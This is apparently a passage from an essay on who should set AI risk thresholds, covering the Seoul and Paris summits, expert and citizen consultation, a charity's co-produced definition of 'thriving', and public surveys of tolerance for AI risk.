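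On the second day, ministers from 27 countries, together with the European Union, signed their own statement. Its text is in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. They named two abilities that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They gave no figure for deaths or damage.

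Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would establish the level of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

According to the democratic argument, the judgement that most needs public authority is how much risk to accept, because the public bears the risk. But governments took responsibility for the word "severe" and left "intolerable" mostly to the companies. They may have thought they couldn't get more from a voluntary agreement. China also left a large gap in the governments' part by sending representatives to the summit but not signing the ministerial statement, so Zhipu.ai made its commitments without its home government making any.

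### From Seoul to 2026

The Centre for Future Generations wrote a set of recommendations, *AI risk thresholds*, for the February 2025 summit in Paris. It proposed that every participating country commit to helping develop standard thresholds and that national AI safety institutes do the technical work.

The summit's official statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, opens instead with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals. Transformer's *Leaked*, a critical article in an AI policy publication, compares the statement with the promise from Seoul and finds that it built on none of the commitments from earlier summits. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank that is also critical, adds that the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

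Specialists kept working on thresholds. At the Paris summit, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought together people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss them, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Six months later, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports an expert survey and a consultation, still described it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to be discussing proposals by 2025, but that year experts at closed meetings in Athens were still exploring diplomatic routes to "measurable and enforceable" red lines, meaning limits that nobody may cross, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

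Legislatures in California and New York have defined catastrophic harm numerically, and the EU's code of practice has companies write down their criteria for acceptable risk. Under these rules, developers still decide how much risk may remain. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, but that these thresholds "remain defined by the developers", with no standardised evaluation or outside verification. The panel offered this as a description and made no recommendation, though many readers will take it as a criticism.

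A government that set a threshold would also have to enforce it. In November 2026, Qiao and colleagues recommended setting capability thresholds in advance where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling how companies deploy their systems.

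### Problems with handing the decision over

Events since Seoul suggest that governments and experts can end up waiting for each other to set thresholds. The ministers wanted more empirical data, while DeepMind is waiting for society to decide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in the technology, so they are likely to ask experts what the threshold should be.

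For "severe", officials and scientists don't need to wait for each other. A legislature can decide that an attack with 200 deaths calls for emergency powers while scientists separately estimate the chance of one. "Adequate" is harder because nobody can sensibly decide how much protection to demand without knowing what it would cost and how well it would work, so experts and officials would have to consult each other repeatedly.

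International climate policy shows how long such a decision can take. The UN climate convention of 1992 commits countries to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but leaves the meaning of "dangerous" to political judgement. Governments didn't write a temperature limit into a treaty until the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C.

Another objection is that a panel needs some threshold to write even a short summary, because it has to leave most things out. The UN panel says its report focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, so its members must have judged what was pressing. A defender of the panel can answer that choosing a topic is a much weaker judgement than calling a harm severe. The panel could also publish a rule, such as covering every risk with at least a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, but that rule is itself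 a threshold. The objection therefore partly succeeds, because scientists can let others decide which harms are severe but must still make some decisions about which harms to mention.

Governments will also disagree, often for good reasons. An attack that kills 50 people kills 1 in 2,000 in a country of 100,000, but 1 in 20 million in a country of a billion. The smaller country could reasonably call it a national catastrophe even if the larger one did not. An international report would then need several thresholds. A single exceedance statement can serve every government that measures harm in deaths, but not one that is mostly concerned about election rigging.

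Officials may also set thresholds to suit their own country's companies. According to the UN panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and those in China produced 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world. Most leading developers are therefore based in the United States or China, and either government might set the threshold for "severe" so high that its companies would never have to hold anything back.

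Governments might set a threshold too high, but that isn't a reason to leave the choice with the companies, which have a more direct interest in a high one. Voters, courts and other countries can at least challenge a threshold that a government has published. If the panel also reports the chances of smaller harms, anyone can see which harms a lenient threshold excludes.

### Asking for the thresholds first

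A panel could make its findings conditional on thresholds that governments name. Suppose one government counts a hospital attack as severe from 50 deaths and another from 200. Using Ruth and Marco's forecasts, the panel could tell the first that the chance of a severe attack this year is 3% and the second that it is 0.75%. No scientist would have made a value judgement about how many deaths are severe. The panel could give the forecasts alone to governments that named no threshold.

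The panel would have to check what each number was for. California chose its figure of 50 casualties to decide which risks a company must plan for. A state deciding when to call in the army would probably choose a different figure.

Governments could also agree on thresholds at the *scoping stage*, when they commission a report and settle what it will cover. Nobody could then adjust the definition to suit the forecasts. A large group of states might agree only on something vague, as the 27 in Seoul did. They might find it easier to agree on a list of sizes, such as 100, 10,000 and 1 million deaths, because no government would have to accept another's idea of severity. But involving governments this early also gives them a chance to keep awkward subjects out of the report. The panel could reduce that risk by accepting their thresholds but choosing the subjects itself.

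Or a government could ask the public. Before the Paris summit, several organisations consulted more than 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations. Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025), in *10 AI Governance Priorities*, report that risk thresholds were among the main concerns. After the summit they asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten proposals, with ten points for a first choice, nine for a second and so on. Legally binding red lines came top with an average of 7.25 points, while regular scientific reports on AI risks came seventh with 4.21. The sample was small, and the respondents were anonymous and described their own expertise.

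The consultation showed that people wanted thresholds, but it didn't produce any. Jeanmaire and colleagues recommended "technical working groups" to define them, which would leave the decision to experts again.

A citizens' assembly might get further. A few dozen or a few hundred randomly chosen people would hear evidence and argue about it for several days before voting, which would give them time for hard comparisons, such as 50 deaths against 5,000 lost homes. They would still depend on the experts who briefed them, so the choice of experts could influence the threshold they set.

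### How a charity and its clients defined "thriving"

Alexandrova and Fabian favour *co-production*, in which researchers and the people affected by a thick term define it together and share responsibility for the results. They tried it with Turn2us, a British charity that gives emergency grants to people in financial trouble, helps them apply for benefits and campaigns against poverty. Turn2us wanted to know what "thriving" means for someone who is short of money, and whether its work helped people thrive.

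Alexandrova and Fabian distinguish three groups with different expertise. The charity's clients know what hardship is like, its staff know how services work in practice, and academics know the theories and the techniques of measurement. The project brought the groups together in stages:

| Stage | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | Users of Turn2us's services, who sent 1,550 responses | Described what thriving meant to them, gave their views on standard theories of well-being and explained what others misunderstand about people in their position |
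| Working group | People with experience of sudden financial insecurity, Turn2us staff and academics, equally represented | Studied the survey, interviewed one another and agreed on a preliminary theory |
| Board review | The charity's directors | Commented on the theory |
| Workshop | The working group and 12 more people with experience of hardship | Suggested changes and approved a final report |
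| Second survey | Readers of the charity's newsletter | Considered whether to endorse the report |

Each member of the working group interviewed at least one person from each of the other two groups. The academics analysed the 23 interviews for common themes, and the others debated and revised the analysis. Someone from Turn2us chaired the meetings and drew up rules to stop any member from dominating. The project paid its non-academic partners the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors.

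The people who joined at the workshop mostly wanted to change the theory's language and presentation rather than its substance, which is modest evidence that the smaller group hadn't missed anything obvious.

The project produced an account of thriving under financial insecurity and some possible survey questions, but no validated scale. The group realised early on that one measure wouldn't suit all of the charity's work. Turn2us had also found that ready-made measures worked poorly for it. Some questionnaires were too long for people desperate for help, and standard questions about well-being barely registered the changes its help made.

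The study supports Alexandrova and Fabian's claim that co-production is feasible. It doesn't show that the resulting definition is better than one the academics could have written alone, because nobody compared the two. The participants had also been in touch with the charity, and those in the working group had time for long discussions, so they may not be typical of people in poverty. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that the method can turn into a box-ticking exercise or a public relations tool, and that involving lay people in technical work may make the measure less accurate. They also doubt that the method suits national or international statistics, where the people affected are too numerous and too varied.

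That last limit matters most for an AI panel, whose findings concern nearly everyone. Co-production looks more promising for particular harms that have already happened. Patients, nurses and emergency planners who have been through a hospital computer failure could help decide which of its effects to call "severe", and they might well mention effects that a count of deaths leaves out. Nobody has lived through an AI-assisted pandemic, although survivors of COVID-19 have lived through something close to it. The Turn2us group decided what thriving consists of but not how much of it is enough. A group that did the same for "severe" would know which losses to count but would still have to decide how large those losses must be.

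### How much risk the public would accept

Surveys are a cheaper way to find out what people think, and at least one has measured tolerance for AI risk directly. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports the answers of 933 Australians. It found that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

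Noetel uses the survey to argue for regulation, but the figure of 4,000 in the title comes from comparing aviation, with about 150 deaths a year, with experts' forecasts of catastrophe, not from the respondents' answers. It implies 600,000 deaths a year, which makes sense only as an average over a small chance of an enormous disaster. The forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, so even by their estimates there will probably be no such deaths.

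The answers are also hard to turn into a threshold. If 94% expected aviation-level safety and only half refused the 1% risk, at least 44% expected that level of safety but didn't refuse the risk. Their answers may still be consistent, because the question about aviation mentioned no reward while the other offered an enormous one, a difference that Fischhoff and colleagues would expect to matter. But a survey can therefore make the public look strict or fairly tolerant, depending on what it offers in return for the risk.

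AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely American voters, notes that researchers have rarely measured the public's preferences on AI oversight against the trade-offs involved. A legislature that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to decide which benefits to mention in a poll question, and that choice could change the answer.
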